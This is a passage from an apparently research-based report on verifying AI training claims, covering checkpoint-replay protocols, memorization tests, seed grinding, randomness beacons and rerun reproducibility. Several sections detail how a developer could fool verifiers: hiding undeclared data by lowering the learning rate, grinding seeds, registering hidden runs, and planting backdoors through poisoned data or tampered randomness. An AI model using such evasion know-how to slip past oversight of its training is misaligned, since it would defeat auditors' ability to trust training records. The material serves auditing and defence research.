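Suppose 0.5 percent of the trained examples fall below the cutoff. In an honest segment, λ is 0.5/10, or 5 percent, so the developer skipped at most 5 percent of the data. If the developer skipped half the segment, 5.25 percent of the examples fall below the cutoff and λ rises to 52.5 percent. A low λ shows that the developer skipped little of the segment. Since λ is only an upper bound, a high value doesn't prove by itself that data was skipped, but the verifier can use it to decide which segments to replay.

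The derivation assumes that the developer skips examples at random, which a dishonest developer has no reason to do. If the skipped texts closely resemble others that it kept, the model will improve on them anyway, so λ could fall below the true share. The derivation also assumes that skipping data leaves the cutoff unchanged. This matters less because the term it affects can't be negative, so the ceiling holds even if the assumption is false.

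### The full check and its price

The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, recomputes the seed, and rejects the transcript if W₀ is wrong. It then samples about 1 percent of each segment for the order test and the ceiling on skipped data. It also checks that the validation loss changes smoothly between checkpoints and that the weights move about as far in each segment as in neighbouring ones. It replays every segment that fails one of these checks, plus a few chosen at random.

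A replayed segment passes if the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Smaller updates therefore get a smaller tolerance, which closes the loophole that defeated the fixed tolerance used in 2021.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests take 1.3 percent as much computation as training. For each sampled position, the verifier computes four losses: two for an example from the segment (before and after the segment), one for a validation example, and one for an example from elsewhere in the run. Computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same example, so computing four losses for 1 percent of the data takes 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or 1.3 percent, of the training computation.

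This figure excludes replay, which can easily take more compute. With 18 segments, replaying one adds 5.6 percent to the training compute. More frequent checkpoints reduce the compute needed for each replay but require more storage.

### Results on honest and false records

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues used the 18,000-step run described at the start, which trained the language model GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the data. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI had published these models with their checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

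In the honest runs, memorization peaked where the theory predicted. The pattern also appeared in a GPT-2 run with two passes through the data, and it vanished when the researchers compared the checkpoints with the wrong data order. It was clearer in larger models: it had nearly disappeared by the end of training for the 70-million-weight Pythia, but was still clear in the last few checkpoints of the largest one. That is encouraging for audits of large models, though the largest Pythia tested, at a billion weights, is still small.

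They then built four kinds of false record:

| False record | How they built it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Switched to a second GPT-2 run after the 9th checkpoint | An abrupt jump in the weights, and no trace of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Blended the weights of two real checkpoints to fill the gap between them | No memorization of the claimed data, although the validation loss looked normal |
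| Skipped data | Left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the reported examples | A raised ceiling λ |
| Undeclared data | Added 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent more data in the form of computer code, to one segment | An unusually large weight change, confirmed by replay |

The test for skipped data worked well on GPT-2, where λ distinguished even the 5 percent case from honest training across 20 random samples. The ceiling was too loose to be useful on the smallest Pythia model but tight on the two larger ones. With checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, λ for an honest segment of the largest model was about 5 percent, so a verifier could still rule out large omissions but not small ones.

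The memorization tests couldn't detect undeclared data, because a verifier can't measure the loss on examples it doesn't know about. Only the size of the weight change and the replay revealed this data. In a further experiment on the 70-million-weight Pythia, Choi and colleagues added 1/32 more data to one segment, and replay again distinguished the false segment from an honest one.

### Additions the protocol misses

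These experiments provide little evidence about small additions. A GPT-2 segment contains about 490 million tokens, so a 5 percent addition is nearly 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 novels. A developer who secretly adds one novel changes the segment by about 0.03 percent. Choi and colleagues tested no additions near that size and don't claim to catch them.

Backdoors are especially hard to detect. Liu and Sharma cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The poisoned share therefore shrinks in larger datasets, and so does the effect a verifier could hope to see. A developer could also plant a backdoor without extra data by making a small direct change to the weights, which Choi and colleagues list among the attacks their protocol doesn't catch.

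A larger addition can also escape detection if the developer confines it to a few segments and keeps the weight change inconspicuous. The verifier then depends on random replays, and if one segment out of 18 is false, replaying three at random finds it only one time in six. Spreading the additions over the whole run is riskier for the developer because almost any random replay would include a false segment.

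The tests compensate for one another's weaknesses, which makes combined attacks hard to assess. A trainer who deletes as many examples as they add keeps the weight change normal, but the limit on skipped data should reveal the deletions. Choi and colleagues warn that other combinations of attacks might defeat tests that work well individually.

In 2026 Liu and Sharma compared this approach with their own system on runs with substituted, added and removed text. They found the 2023 method reasonably fast but unable to detect added data reliably. They explain that a model can show every expected sign of having learned the declared data and also have learned something else. This agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which replay was needed to detect added data.

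### Secrets and hardware

The verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Reuel and colleagues list this requirement among the protocol's main drawbacks, along with its weakness against small harmful additions. They also point out that the protocol doesn't apply when the data are unknown before training, as in reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues suggest, but didn't build, a system in which the developer hands over only hashes at first and supplies the full files inside a secure computing cluster during the check.

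The verifier also needs hardware similar enough to the developer's to replay segments, although the results don't have to match exactly. This could be a serious obstacle if the developer uses proprietary chips. The preprint outlines a way to reduce how much the verifier must replay. The developer reruns a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, and the verifier applies the whole protocol to those checkpoints. If each round divides a segment into ten, two rounds reduce a 1,000-step replay to 10 steps. But the memorization tests would have to work on much shorter stretches of training, and Choi and colleagues did not test whether they do.

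### Traces that outlast the run

Later research supports the idea that data order leaves a measurable trace, and shows that the trace can survive in the finished model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights assigned higher probability to texts from later in their training. The correlations between a text's position in training and its probability were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can make them detectable. With a million texts, a correlation of 0.01 lies ten standard errors from zero.

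Kuditipudi and colleagues used their test to find a false claim about the training of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular public model that researchers had been using to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of its dataset with the duplicates removed, but they found that it matched the order of the original dataset, duplicates included, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The error was presumably a labelling mistake, and finding it required no retraining.

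These p-values are exact only if the developer shuffled the data at random. An outsider normally has to trust that this happened, but a dataset-derived seed would let anyone check it. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles. An order test would then not require the whole dataset, but the seed check would still need a digest of every example.

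*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports related evidence from inside models. After models were fine-tuned in six stages, their average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in training order.

Starting weights also leave a statistical fingerprint, which models in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) still carried after training on about 10 billion tokens. The fingerprints did not converge when models with different starting weights were trained on the same data in the same order. A verifier might use such a fingerprint to connect a finished model to its claimed seed even if some checkpoints were missing.

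*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives a practical example of checking starting weights. The researchers used PolyPythias, a public set of models, to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. Three of these models supposedly shared the data order of Pythia-160M but started from different weights. The researchers examined rows of the weight matrix that correspond to no real token. The training data never affect these rows, which only shrink at a predictable rate, so they preserve evidence of the starting weights.

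The three models turned out to have the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M. They were slightly perturbed repetitions of one run, but by the end of training they were about as far from the original as models trained on the data in a different order. Under the 2023 protocol, a verifier would have found the wrong starting weights at the first comparison.

### Why the settings are less secure than the seed

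The seed is computed from the training data and the 32-bit number, but not from the settings M, which the developer reports with the rest of the transcript. The verifier can check some settings indirectly. For example, the starting weights W₀ must fit the stated architecture and scaling. But W₀ provides no similar evidence about the learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) or the optimizer's constants. Only replaying the training tests these properly, and the verifier replays only a few segments.

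Choi and colleagues give the example of a developer who temporarily uses a lower learning rate than it reports. How far the weights move depends on both the data and the learning rate, so a lower rate can hide the extra movement that undeclared data would cause. Replaying that segment at the reported rate should still give a different result, but the segment no longer looks suspicious, so the verifier will replay it only by chance. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without harming the model.

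The settings also affect how strongly a model retains its data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, took finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and measured their loss on each batch from training. For a given learning-rate schedule, the shape of the resulting curve depended mainly on one quantity:

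τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total training tokens).

τ is roughly the share of the run over which the final weights average past updates. Runs with the same τ but different settings retained their data in nearly the same pattern. The finished model did no better on batches trained at a learning rate of zero than on unseen text.

Choi and colleagues measure memorization right after each segment, so these curves don't apply directly. But training at a learning rate near zero barely changes either measure, and they too saw weaker memorization as the rate fell towards the end of training. An honestly trained segment with a very low rate can therefore look as if the developer had skipped its data. λ then rises towards 100 percent and the verifier replays the segment, so the error adds computation but doesn't let a cheating developer pass.

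A simple fix would be to add a digest of the settings to the seed formula. A developer that later reported a different learning-rate schedule would then get the wrong starting weights, as already happens if it changes the data. This would stop a developer from changing its reported settings after the run, but not from committing to false settings at the start and training with others, because the learning rate has no low-compute test comparable to the one for data order. According to Choi and colleagues, Shavit's earlier framework defined the harder problem of verifying the settings too, but did not solve it.

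*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, fixes more in advance. The public description of the task specifies the optimizer, the loss, the batch schedule, the random seeds and every other input to a replay. A committee then reruns selected intervals from states the provider has committed to. The provider reports no settings, so it can't misreport them, but it can still depart from the specified ones in intervals that nobody replays. The committee also still has to accept small mismatches, because its hardware may round differently from the provider's.

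## Trying many seeds and reporting one

A developer can train a model a hundred times with different seeds, pick the run with the best score, and only then publish a commitment to its seed and settings. The developer can then announce the start of training and repeat that run, which will pass every check described so far. The verifier learns the result of that run but not that the developer tried 99 other seeds first.

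Whether it is dishonest to try many seeds and report one depends on the claim. A company that sells a single model may pick the best of several, as long as it measures the chosen model fairly. The same choice misleads people if the company presents the score as what its training method usually achieves, or says that it made only one run.

### How much the seed changes the result

The effect can be very large even when accuracy hardly varies. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each at about 99.4 percent accuracy. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. They then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change to the pixels below a certain size would alter the network's answer. At one such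 size, the program succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. For networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that claimed to improve this kind of robustness. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2 to just under 10 points, and none reported a confidence interval. The comparison is rough, because 28.9 points is the spread at the pixel change where the networks differed most, and results may vary less across seeds with methods designed for robustness than with ordinary training. But without a reported spread, readers can't tell whether a gain came from the method or the seed.

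A language model's average score across many tests tends to vary less from run to run than its score on one narrow test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, whose average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A preliminary training stage on artificial data raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so that gain looks real. But on a test of grammar the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with only one run could have reported either harm or benefit.

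In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model was trained on the answers it gave most often. Its accuracy rose by 4 points with one seed but fell with two others, by 2.8 points and 1 point. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the usual margin of error suggests. That margin, 3.4 points either way for a test of 1,000 questions, accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test.

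Fixing one source of randomness reduces the variation between runs only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss in groups of five runs of a model with 300 million weights. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in test scores between models with 1.3 billion weights that saw the same data in the same order. A commitment scheme that fixes only the data order or only the starting weights therefore leaves the developer almost as much room to choose among runs as one that fixes neither.

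### What the best of many runs is worth

Suppose a developer makes n equally good runs whose scores follow a bell curve. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above the mean, then the probability that all n scores are below that level is Φ(x)ⁿ. The average best score can be calculated from this formula.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the same effect on about 2,000 tabular datasets. Roth used random forests, which combine many randomly built decision trees, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

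| Seeds tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Roth's average gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 |

The measured gains grow in almost exactly the proportion the bell curve predicts. In another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds gave a larger gain of 0.045, so the size of the gain depends on the set-up. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its training problem has a single best solution that every seed reaches.

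The bell curve also fits a much larger set of neural network runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports 500 runs of an image classifier, with a mean accuracy of 77.56 percent and a standard deviation of 0.68 points. The formula predicts a best accuracy of 78.6 percent in 10 runs, 79.3 percent in 100 and 79.63 percent in 500, close to the actual best of 79.64 percent.

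Some results vary far more. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained 100 models to trade Taiwanese shares under one protocol. The median model returned 190 percent over the test period, less than the 240 percent from buying equal amounts of all the shares and holding them. Two models returned 1,128 and 2,222 percent. A developer who published only the best model could claim nine times the buy-and-hold return, even though the method usually returns less than buying and holding.

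Statistical tests don't solve the problem, because they are valid only if nobody selected the runs. The 500-run study showed this with a second set of 500 runs, which adapted an existing model to the same images. It repeatedly drew ten results, labelled the best three a "proposed method" and compared them with three random results from the same set. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a standard test should have found a difference in about 50 of 1,000 comparisons, but it found one in 141. A looser rule, which declares an improvement whenever the two averages differ by more than their combined standard deviations, did so in 345. The scores in this set had a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so the supposed improvements were also too small to matter.

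### Luck that lasts and luck that doesn't

A run can score high because the model is better or because it happens to suit the test questions. A second test helps distinguish these causes. If scores on the two tests have correlation r, a run that beats the mean by 2.5 standard deviations on the first test, as the best of 100 seeds might, should beat it by about 2.5r on the second. Le and Cao cite a 2023 study by Jordan in which r was 0.031, so the best of 100 seeds would keep an advantage of less than a tenth of a standard deviation on the second test.

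In Roth's experiments, the gain from choosing among ten seeds fell from 0.137 on datasets of 50 rows to 0.059 at 2,000 rows and 0.007 at 5,000. Larger datasets leave less noise to exploit. Roth cautions that the pattern may not hold for images or text.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an open and sensible way of selecting seeds. The probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds, chose the seed that did best on one set of examples, and measured it on another. The chosen seed's loss on the second set was typically 0.003 lower than the median seed's, while the difference between the best design and a simple one was 0.039.

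A fresh test is thus a good remedy when the claim is about the quality of one model, but it is less useful when the claim is about the method. In Le and Cao's experiment with digits, networks that did well on half of the images nearly always did well on the other half. The lucky networks really were more robust, but another run of the same method might not produce a network as robust.

### Unequal tuning

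Researchers can also try many settings and report only the best result. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher tries 50 combinations of settings for the new one but only 5 for the old one, then reports the best score for each. If scores vary across combinations as the scores in the table do, the new method will appear better by an average of 2.25 − 1.16, or about 1.1 standard deviations.

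Roth tested this kind of search with a pool of 19 configurations. Compared with a random choice, picking the configuration with the best test score raised the reported AUC by 0.022 with 5 to choose from and by 0.044 with all 19. A researcher who tried 19 configurations of one method and 5 of an identical method would therefore report a difference of 0.022 between them. Unlike the gain from seeds, the gain from tuning hardly shrank on large datasets, because some configurations really are better. The gain is therefore partly real, but it comes from the search rather than the new method.

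Lin and colleagues were more careful and fixed the rule for choosing a winner before scoring any variant. They then retrained the winner, which had three times the original learning rate, with 100 seeds. Its median excess return on the validation years was 13.3 percent, against 6.0 percent for the original. In the test period it beat the passive strategy 35 times in 100, against 29 for the original, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rerunning the unchanged original as a control reproduced most of the margin by which the winner had won the first search.

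A commitment to the final settings does not reveal any of this. To support a comparison between methods, the developer would have to commit to the combinations of settings it will try for each method, the number of runs, and the rule for picking a winner.

### Choosing a seed without training

Few developers could afford to train a frontier model a hundred times. But the seed directly determines the starting weights and the data order, so a developer can inspect both for millions of seeds without training anything. Seed grinding therefore takes the least compute when the developer wants particular starting weights or a particular data order rather than a high score.

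Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, but the developer can still try many seeds because it adds a 32-bit number of its own choice. Suppose the developer wants k particular documents to fall in the last of 18 segments, since models remember recent text best. Each document lands there with probability 1/18, so all k land there in about one of every 18ᵏ orders.

| Documents wanted in the last segment | Orders needed on average | Suitable values among the 4.3 billion |
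|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 million | about 2,300 |
| 7 | 612 million | about 7 |
| 8 | 11 billion | probably none |
| 10 | 3.6 trillion | almost certainly none |

If shuffling the dataset takes one second, 100 processors can try 1.9 million orders in a little over five hours. Looser goals are even easier to reach. Of 250 documents, about 14 would land in the last segment by chance, but the best of 4.3 billion orders would put about 40 there.

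The developer can also get around the 32-bit limit, because editing any example also produces a new seed. If 42 documents each have two equally acceptable versions, the developer can form 4.4 trillion datasets, more than the ten-document goal requires. The only remaining obstacle is the computing time needed to try them. At one second per shuffle, trying 3.6 trillion orders would take 100 processors more than a thousand years, although a faster way of finding a document's position would reduce this.

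The protocol's hash function stops a developer from fitting a second dataset to a finished run, but it doesn't stop them from sampling many data orders that follow the protocol before the run and keeping the one they prefer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can plant a backdoor in one simple family of models by tampering only with the random choices. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can feasibly detect the backdoor, even with the weights and training data.

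### Drawing the seed after the commitment

The developer can't grind a seed that doesn't exist until it has finished choosing everything else. It first commits to the data, code and settings, and registers the digest c. At a later time fixed in advance, a public randomness beacon publishes a value R, and the run must use the seed

s = H(c, R).

A beacon publishes random values on a schedule. The drand network, run by organisations called the League of Entropy, produces one every three seconds. Its members jointly sign each round, and a group of members below a set size cannot predict the signature or produce a different valid one.

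Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, built a system of this kind for a related problem. The owner of a private dataset commits to every item, and a later beacon value determines which items the owner must show to an auditor. Their analysis of timing and repeated attempts applies almost unchanged to training seeds.

When the seed comes from a beacon, a developer gains almost nothing by searching over seeds in private. A developer that found a seed giving the image classifier 79.3 percent, but must train with a new one, should expect about 77.6 percent again. What it learned about good settings remains useful, as it should. With a beacon seed, the chance that the five documents from the earlier example all land in the last segment is 1 in 1.9 million.

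This protection works only if the developer commits before the random value is public, so Karamuk and colleagues have independent servers record when each commitment arrives. A dishonest server could help the developer cheat by accepting a commitment after the value is public and signing a receipt with an earlier time, and checking that receipt alone would not reveal the fraud. The verifier therefore names several servers beforehand and requires a receipt from each, so that one honest server is enough to block the fraud.

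Small delays can let a developer choose between two seeds. If each server uses the first beacon value after the commitment reaches it, two servers can assign different values to the same commitment. In tests with three servers, this happened in half of the trials when arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds. Karamuk and colleagues solve the problem by having the developer sign a round number inside the commitment. Every server must use the beacon value from two rounds after the signed round or reject the submission. Servers that accepted a commitment under this rule never disagreed about the round.

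Sources of public randomness vary in how safe they are. Some beacons use a delay function, a computation that takes a fixed time even on many processors, so that nobody should know the result early. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, point out that an attacker with faster hardware may still see the result first, and that a party who controls publication can suppress results it dislikes. They model the attacker as an investor who compares the reward with the cost of computing, and find that many proposed delays of a few seconds are too short. A training run needs only one seed and can easily wait an hour for it, so its designers can use a much longer delay.

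Public seeds also conflict with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data. The guarantee fails if outsiders can predict the noise, and anyone can regenerate the noise if its seed depends only on public values. The developer could add a secret to the seed formula, commit to that secret before the beacon value appears, and disclose it only to the verifier. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this disclosure for simple models with a single best solution. The developer commits to the noise and proves that it has the right distribution without revealing it.

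### Seeds from a blockchain

A blockchain can serve as the source of randomness, since each block has a hash that is hard to predict. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, propose a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by training models instead of solving useless puzzles. Each participant must use the seed

φ = Hash(previous block, participant's identity).

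The seed depends on the previous block, so a participant can't submit a model it prepared earlier, even one that solves the task well. The seed also depends on the participant's identity, so a participant who copies somebody else's model will have the wrong seed. The participant publishes a hash of the weights after each stage, and the verifier replays a few random stages.

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image tasks with 1,000 stages each. Prepared and stolen models never passed, even when each verifier replayed only one stage, because every stage used the wrong random choices. Participants who did part of the training honestly sometimes passed, depending on how much they skipped and how many stages the verifiers replayed.

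The seed protects Zhao and colleagues' system better than it would protect a claim about a model's score. The system pays participants for doing the prescribed computation, so they gain little from a seed that happens to give high accuracy. A developer who wants a high score would gain from such a seed, and could get more seeds from the formula by waiting for another block or using another identity. With 1,000 identities, the developer would get 1,000 seeds from the same block. Whoever assembles a block may also be able to discard it if its hash is unfavourable, but would lose the reward for that block.

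The formula also omits the data and settings, because the system assigns the task separately. A developer that could choose its data after seeing the block could adapt the data to the seed. Using the formula for training claims would require including a commitment to the data and settings in the hash, fixing the block number in advance, and checking that each identity belongs to a different organisation.

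### Counting the attempts

Neither a beacon nor a blockchain stops a developer from registering ten commitments, training ten models and revealing only the best. Each seed is random, but the reported score is still the best of ten.

Hidden attempts weaken spot checks too. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, a dataset of 1,000 items contains 10 bad ones, and the beacon selects 100 for inspection. The owner has a 35% chance of escaping detection, which rises to 88% if it can register five versions and show only the most favourable draw.

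Their remedy is a registry that allows only one commitment per name. A name consists of the owner's signing key, a label and a number. The auditor fixes the name before the draw, and the servers reject a second commitment under it. A regulator could likewise assign a name to a planned training run and accept results only under that name.

The developer might still abandon a run and ask for a new name. Karamuk and colleagues consider an owner who sees an unfavourable draw, claims that a server failed to respond, and tries again. The excuse would be plausible, since in one series of tests only 39 of 70 immediate submissions reached all three servers in time. The auditor therefore checks what the servers recorded. If any of them holds a commitment under the old name, the owner must complete that audit or fail it. This rule is strict, since an honest owner can fail because of someone else's technical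 fault. Better timing reduced the problem, and 126 of 140 submissions succeeded.

Training needs a more forgiving rule, since long runs often crash or go wrong for innocent reasons. Allowing two restarts with new seeds would let a developer who can judge the outcome early enough to restart report the best of three runs, which raises the expected result by 0.85 standard deviations. A registry could instead require the developer to resume from the last committed checkpoint with the same random state. If the run has to start again, the new seed could come from a beacon round fixed by the original commitment, and the developer would have to keep the abandoned run's checkpoints for inspection. The verifier could then count the attempts and check whether the stated reason for each restart was true.

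The registry's weak point is identity, because anyone can create as many signing keys as they like. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who accepts any name or key has no protection. They intend their system for a group of invited institutions with one identity each. Without that limit, a company could spread its attempts among its subsidiaries. Even under one name, a company could register several runs as unrelated projects, and since the digests hide their contents, outsiders couldn't tell that the runs differed only in their seeds. To detect this, the verifier would need the right to see the contents behind every digest.

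A registry can't show that a developer made no secret runs. But if seeds must come from a beacon, the developer can't present a secret run as the registered one, because the seeds won't match. Secret runs are then useful mainly for choosing settings.

### Reporting every seed on a list

When training runs take little enough compute to repeat, the developer can commit to a list of seeds and report every result. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recommends a similar approach for companies that explain an automated decision by showing what change to the application would have reversed it. Such explanations can depend on the seed, and a company may prefer to show the most flattering one, so the paper suggests declaring the seeds in advance or combining the results of several.

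The best of ten runs overstates the expected result by 1.54 standard deviations on average, whereas the average of all ten has no upward bias and a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations. Reporting all ten results also lets readers see how much they vary.

The developer could still choose a favorable list of seeds. If it tries 1,000 seeds in private and registers the best ten, their average score will be about 2.7 standard deviations too high, and the ten scores will be close enough together to make the result look reliable. Using a simple pattern, such as Le and Cao's seeds of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, leaves less room for this. A randomness beacon is safer, because the developer can generate the whole list from one value that the beacon publishes after the commitment.

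Auditors can confirm the reported scores by rerunning the declared seeds, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* warns that this doesn't show whether the developer left out other results. Auditors also have to compare the results with the registered list and count any missing run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could drop its worst results and blame a broken machine.

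Training with ten seeds costs ten times as much as training with one, which rules the method out for the largest models. A developer could instead train smaller versions of the model with a list of seeds, to show how much the results vary, and make one registered run at full size with a seed from a beacon. The verifier could then estimate how much of the final score to attribute to luck, provided that the large model's results vary about as much as those of the small ones.

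## Rerunning a training run from the same seed

A seed from a public beacon settles every random choice a training program makes, but two runs that make the same choices can still end with different weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by rebuilding publicly released training runs from their original seeds. They wanted to know whether a second run on the same data would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. This required them to repeat somebody else's training as exactly as possible, as a verifier would.

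### Rebuilding a released run

The originals came from DataDecide, a collection of small language models from the research institute Ai2. For each of 25 training datasets, it contains three runs of a 1-billion-weight model, differing only in their seed. Ai2 had released the checkpoints without the training settings, so Chang and colleagues recovered the settings from Ai2's code. They took the last version of the launch script that still supported the right model sizes, gave it the arguments they found in Ai2's training scripts, and changed only details like file paths and logging. They couldn't match Ai2's chips or be sure of matching its software, because they had a different type of chip, Nvidia's H200, and didn't know the exact library versions in Ai2's software image.

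They could check the seeds before training anything, because DataDecide includes the weights at step 0. For each released run they examined, one seed reproduced every starting weight exactly. The other seeds they tried matched only the normalization weights, which all start at one whatever the seed. This was the starting-weight check of Choi and colleagues, carried out by outsiders on a real release with almost no computing.

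Checking the data order took more work. Chang and colleagues rebuilt the order from the seed, then looked for traces of recent text in the model, as Choi and colleagues also do. They measured the loss of released models with 150 million weights on the 50 batches before step 1,250. Each model's loss was about 0.30 lower on the batches from the order rebuilt from its own seed than on those from any other order.

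### A tolerance that honest runs failed

Once the seed and data order were confirmed, the group registered a prediction that a rerun of a 150-million-weight model would match the released model's results to within hardware noise. They had planned to estimate that noise from two evaluations of a single checkpoint, but Ai2 had never evaluated a checkpoint twice. They fell back on a tolerance of 1 percent, which the rerun had to meet on all eleven test sets at every step for which Ai2 had logged a result.

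The largest difference was 4.7 percent, at step 10,000, and results on one test set still differed by 2.0 percent at the final step, 38,157.

The registered rule required them to stop and diagnose the problem before attempting a larger model. They trained the small model again for 7,500 steps, with the same seed, code and settings. From step 1,250 onwards, the largest gap at each evaluation ranged from 2.6 to 15.6 percent between their own two runs, and from 2.1 to 4.5 percent between their first rerun and Ai2's original, so the first rerun was at least as close to Ai2's model as to its own repetition. They went ahead with the larger models, and acknowledge that this diagnosis was not part of the registered plan.

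If a regulator had written the same 1 percent tolerance into a rule, it would have accused an honest developer and needed a second rerun to discover the mistake. Setting a sensible tolerance for a run requires knowing how much that kind of run varies when the same people repeat it.

### Where the runs part

To find out when runs begin to differ, Chang and colleagues started three runs of the 1-billion-weight model from identical weights, two on one machine and one on another of the same type. They had predicted a difference by step 10, but it appeared at step 1, in at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights.

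The first difference between the runs was 0.0000025, measured as the distance between the two weight vectors divided by the length of one of them. By step 100 it had grown more than 7,000-fold, to about 0.02, and it was nearly the same whether or not the runs shared a machine. The losses, printed to four digits, matched until somewhere between steps 7 and 26. Until then, a verifier comparing loss curves would have seen perfect agreement, even though almost every part of the model already differed.

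After a full run of 69,369 steps, a rerun with the same seed ended almost as far from the original (a distance of 1.34) as a run with a new seed (1.42). The second distance is about the square root of two, which is the distance expected between two unrelated vectors of length one.

The rerun was just as good a model by ordinary measures. Its average loss on the test sets was 2.649, against a mean of 2.655 for the three released runs, well within their normal spread. Its weak points had changed, though. The group gave all the models the same safety training and correlated their refusal rates prompt by prompt:

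| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained weights, with different seeds for the safety training | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

In further reruns, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order added no detectable similarity. A verifier who reruns all of pretraining and compares the final models can therefore barely tell whether the developer used the claimed seed.

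Short training runs are much easier to check. Chang and colleagues also tried to reproduce Ai2's fine-tuning of another model, OLMo 2 1B. The weights from their first attempt were a distance of 4,955 from Ai2's, whereas changing the fine-tuning seed moved the weights by only 42.6. The gap arose because Ai2 had started from a different branch of the repository, not from the weights named in the fine-tuned model's card. When the group started from that branch, the distance fell to 15.6.

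The group then repeated the last stage of fine-tuning from Ai2's own intermediate model, using Ai2's seed. The result was 1.72 away from Ai2's model. Two repetitions of one run on the group's own machines were 1.67 apart, while changing the seed produced a distance of at least 3.04. At this scale, a rerun could reveal a false claim about the starting weights or the seed, even if it did not match the original exactly.

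### One seed, five trading records

Small differences matter most when training uses its own earlier results as input. In the trading study described earlier, Lin and colleagues repeated one run five times with the same seed, settings and device. The validation score ranged from −5.1 to +33.5 percent. In the test period, the worst repetition trailed the buy-and-hold strategy by 83.1 percentage points and the best beat it by 306.7. The repetitions with that one seed covered about 70 percent of the range that the study found across 100 different seeds.

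The seed worked as intended, since two processes with the same seed built bit-identical starting weights. Lin and colleagues suggest, but did not measure, how the runs then diverged. The program buys the 15 shares with the highest scores, so a difference in a score's last digit can change which share ranks fifteenth. The purchase affects what the model learns from next, and this effect can grow over 1,200 rounds of training.

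Because runs from the same seed can give different results, a beacon seed doesn't prevent selective reporting. A developer can train five times from one registered seed and publish the best result, and the seed, the settings and the number of registrations will all pass inspection. Only requiring a replay to match the original run exactly would tie the commitment to a single outcome.

### Why the order of addition matters

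Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a simple example in the 16-bit format, where the largest numbers are spaced 32 apart. Take

a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1.

Adding a and b first gives 0, and adding c then gives 1. Adding b and c first should give −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504. Adding a then gives 0, so the two machines get different results even though both followed the rules of arithmetic.

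A training step contains billions of additions, and several things can change their order:

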